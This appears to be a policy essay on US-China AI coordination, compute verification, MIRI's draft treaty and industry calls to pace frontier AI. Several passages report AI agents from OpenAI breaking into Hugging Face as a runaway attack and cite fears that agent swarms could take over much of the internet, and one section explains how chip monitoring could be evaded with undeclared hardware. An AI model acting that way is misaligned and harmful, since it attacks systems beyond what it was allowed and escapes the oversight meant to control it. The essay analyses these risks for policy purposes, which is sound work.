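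| Agreement | What each state gives up | What it needs to know about the other |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for incidents | Some secrecy about its own accidents | That somebody will answer |
| Shared testing methods | Some knowledge of how it tests models | Very little |
| Matched restraint | Speed, for as long as the rival also holds back | Whether the rival has really slowed down |
| A verified limit or halt | The chance to get there first | Where nearly all the advanced chips are, and what they are doing |
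| A jointly owned project | Sole control of the most capable AI | All of that, and that the host country will not seize the project |

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general. The fact sheet said the two countries had agreed to use it, but the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

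The channel could keep a government from mistaking a runaway AI's attack for one ordered by another state. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company, Hugging Face, in July. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered the attack. A prompt message with technical details that Chinese engineers could check might stop Beijing from retaliating. But a government could also use the channel to blame a deliberate attack on a runaway AI, so the recipient would need to rely more on the technical details than on any apology.

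Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A hotline also doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

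Shared testing is a small step further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This requires little trust, since neither side would promise to hold back a model that failed. It could still be useful. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But some tests would be hard to share. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has to include the right answers, so governments would probably exchange the procedure and keep the questions secret.

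Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but described no specific safety mechanism.

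The American account went further a day later. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. An earlier understanding, that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, was better documented because both governments published it in November 2024.

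Bessent also described two different rules: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a truck by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. The difference matters in practice because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Compliance with either rule would be very hard to verify. An inspector could not be sure that a drone would wait for permission in a war, since a software update could change that overnight. An officer could also be "involved" only formally, by approving every recommendation the machine makes.

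On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" with China and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but not to a bargain between two leaders. They suggest he would accept guardrails only if they barely slowed the United States.

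The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump said Xi would attend. myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* reports that on 4 December he said only that China and Russia would be represented in some way. AI may get little attention because the United States and China have also left tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce for that meeting.

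### Restraint without a treaty

States can slow down together without signing an agreement. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them, and invited the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and neither side waited for a treaty or demanded inspections.

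This kind of restraint is quick to arrange but easy to abandon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it must have been preparing during the pause.

Other countries knew when the Soviet pause in nuclear testing had ended, because instruments abroad can detect large nuclear explosions. A training run is much harder to detect. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, and its founders complain that a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are doing the same, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Governments have the same problem, with higher stakes. If the two states are in a trust game, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to, better information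 might be enough to keep both from racing.

### How to check a limit on training

Verification of a training limit would rest mainly on chips, because a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them and very few factories can make them. No single method is sufficient:

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | Roughly how much computing power each country has | Chips sold or smuggled before the count began, and what any chip is doing |
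| Inspecting data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Undeclared sites, and the purpose of the work |
| Measuring power use and heat | Whether a large site is running | Small sites, and the difference between training a model and serving customers |
| Monitoring workloads | Whether chips are training a model, and on what scale | Chips that carry no monitor, and better algorithms |

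A stricter limit on computing requires a more exact count of chips. If a state hid 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and ran them at 40% of their top speed, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about a month, roughly five times as many as outside researchers think OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. With cooling, they would use perhaps 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellites that measure heat would have a good chance of finding them. But if the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the state could break it in about a month with only 1,000 hidden chips, which would use about 1.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories. Smugglers probably took far more than 1,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 alone.

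Monitoring workloads could reveal what the declared chips are doing without exposing a company's secrets. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one way in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would later give a record of its training to inspectors, who would repeat a few short stretches of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. If a developer declared a million chips and secretly used 1% of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from that run. They would find nothing if the run took place on undeclared chips. Chips would also need recorders that their owners could not tamper with, and the millions already in use were not built for this.

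Training a model has also become harder to distinguish from using it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary work for customers.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a given quality halved every eight months in the years up to 2023. If that rate continued, after two years a developer could use the permitted computing power to build a model that would originally have required eight times as much. A lasting agreement would therefore have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research.

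### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft of such an agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence while people went on using existing AI. David Abecassis, one of its authors, wants states to draw their red lines at things they can observe.

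MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². It allows clusters of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s only in facilities that inspectors monitor. This chip limit supports the training ban, because sixteen H100s at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach the banned level, though less than three weeks to reach the one that requires monitoring. The training ban is very strict, since DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train V3, a model that was already public when MIRI wrote the draft.

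To address better algorithms, MIRI's proposal would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a new algorithm can be written in a notebook, so the coalition would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. The ban would also intrude on universities and small companies that have never trained a frontier model.

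If a country outside the coalition kept working towards superintelligence, members could put pressure on it and eventually disable its projects. MIRI's plan keeps MAIM's threat of sabotage but adds inspections, which would make it much clearer when a state had exceeded the limits.

MIRI thinks the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledges that the political will for it did not exist. The technical claim weakens over time, because each improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips a violator has to hide.

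### Owning the project together

A jointly owned project would go further than shared limits. States would build the most capable AI in a laboratory they controlled together, instead of checking each other's. Advocates of such a project usually model it on one of two organisations.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve European members. Each member has one vote on the governing council, and richer members pay more. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. This openness makes it a good template for AI safety research, where everybody gains if others copy the results, but a poor one for dangerous models that nobody should copy. CERN is also small by the standards of the AI industry. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly 400 times CERN's annual budget.

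Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, resembles a company more than a laboratory. Members' votes depended on their investment. The United States, which had the best technology, began with 61% of the votes through Comsat, an American company. On important questions it needed the support of partners with a further 12.5%, so it could block these decisions but not make them alone. In 2025, Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for a multinational AGI project. This model would suit a government that is ahead and wants allies without giving up its lead.

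For the same reason, Intelsat is a poor model for ending a rivalry. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist peacefully, but a joint AI project that left China out might just be a larger competitor in the race. Including China would mean letting its engineers work on the most capable AI in the world, and Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from even renting advanced AI chips.

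### The failure of the Baruch Plan

States have tried once before to put a decisive technology under joint ownership. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists concluded that inspections alone could not stop a country from secretly diverting uranium to weapons. They proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous activity, from the mines onwards. Anyone else found doing such work would then be breaking the rules.

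President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that violators must face punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order five days later. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. Each proposal required the other side to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own research while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs with no way to check that nobody else was building any.

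Neither government behaved as if it expected the talks to succeed. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, while the talks were under way. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Five days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

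The same disagreement over who moves first could easily prevent an AI agreement. China would want the United States to relax its chip controls before letting inspectors in, and the United States would want the inspections first. Smaller steps might help. Each country could register one large data centre, then ten, so that neither took a big risk at any point. Negotiators in 1946 had few small steps available, since even a few hidden bombs could destroy a few cities. A few hidden chips are much less dangerous, at least while frontier models need so many.

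### The calls to slow down

While the two governments were discussing hotlines, many people in and around the industry wanted something stronger. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement is a few lines long and does not explain who would judge whether scientists agreed or how anyone would enforce the ban.

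In July 2026 industry employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety. He changed his mind because of the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

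His September plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, as some banks do for resident supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with government help where there are legal obstacles. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

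The essay of 30 November turns this into proposals for a law. The law would require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, when it starts using the model internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the most unusual proposal, a "speed limit" that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.

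The more useful the new model is, the more this would slow a company. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, researchers would do with the old model what they could have done in 60 days with the new one, so they would lose 30 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, they would lose 81. The rule would therefore cause little delay while AI gives modest help and much more if an intelligence explosion begins, which is presumably the intention. It could still use up an American lead over China. Three such waits a year at the lower figure would add up to 90 lost days, and Amodei himself thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down or become less able to copy, a six-month lead would last about two years.

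Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this leaves open the important question of whether a pause would be desirable if authoritarian states joined it. Mowshowitz argues that if Amodei's only worry is that those states would carry on, he should say that it would be.

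OpenAI's founders, writing a few hours later, want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

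They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Both companies prefer limits on capability to limits on computing power. Amodei has a good reason, since a fixed computing limit would block safe models and allow dangerous ones as algorithms improved. But inspectors can estimate computing power from chips and electricity, whereas they have to test a model to know what it can do. According to Mowshowitz, companies have not fully given even friendly evaluators the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. They would be far more reluctant to let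 Chinese inspectors in. Capability thresholds therefore suit an American law better than an agreement with China.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

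Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more sympathetic version of the argument. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. A slowdown would tend to keep the companies in the order they were in when it began. He does not think the industry should police itself.

Amodei has reasonable replies. His rules would apply only to frontier developers, so a start-up such as Argil would be exempt. He opposes using federal law to stop states from going further, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want both protections. Anthropic's six-week delay also puts it at some disadvantage, since Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. But none of this would help a challenger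 about to reach the frontier, which would then face rules written around its larger competitors' methods.

The charge is strongest against an agreement among the companies themselves, which is what OpenAI's founders describe. Competitors who jointly decide how good their products may become look much like a cartel, whatever their motives. The objection would be weaker against a law that Congress debated in public and an independent agency enforced. Karpf in effect argues for such a law, so he and Amodei disagree more about whom to trust with regulation than about whether to regulate.

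### What other states could do

Most governments have no frontier developer to slow down. The United States has about 75% of the world's computing power for AI, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times. If the EU and all the remaining countries pooled their shares, they would have only about 10%, which is too little to compete at the frontier but plenty for testing models built elsewhere.

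The countries that make chips and chipmaking tools have more influence. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle refuse to supply either side until both accepted limits, but a threat to cut off the United States would hardly be credible, because Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack and ASML's machines contain American parts. These countries could more easily offer information. Chipmakers know how many advanced chips they have made and who bought them. A shared register of those sales could exist before Washington and Beijing had agreed on anything. It would provide much of the chip count that a training limit needs, but would miss the chips that China makes itself.

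Testing institutes could do something similar for models. Britain set up the first such government institute in 2023. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but testing an unreleased American one requires the developer's cooperation. An institute that both sides trusted could tell each how dangerous the other's models were without revealing how they worked. Singapore, which has good relations with both governments, might be a more acceptable host than a close American ally.

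Importing countries can also set conditions. The European Union already requires developers of the largest models sold there to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers want access to this rich market, but they can avoid the rules by not selling a model, and the most dangerous models may never go on sale. China is also seeking customers and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026), so a government that Washington pressed too hard could turn to China instead.

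The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* goes beyond a coalition and calls for a United Nations process on verification, with a major role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks, and eventually a body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes such a body unlikely soon, but work on how to verify an agreement can proceed without his consent. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, which will give its prime minister a place to promote the AI pact Downing Street has proposed.

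Smaller countries have started an arms agreement before. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing the United Nations in 1958 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly supported the idea unanimously in 1961, and Aiken was the first to sign the treaty in 1968. The treaty succeeded largely because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it let them keep their own. An AI agreement, by contrast, would have to restrain the countries leading in AI. Other states could make that easier by having the chip register, tests and inspectors ready, so that a president frightened into wanting a limit would not have to wait years for a way to check compliance.
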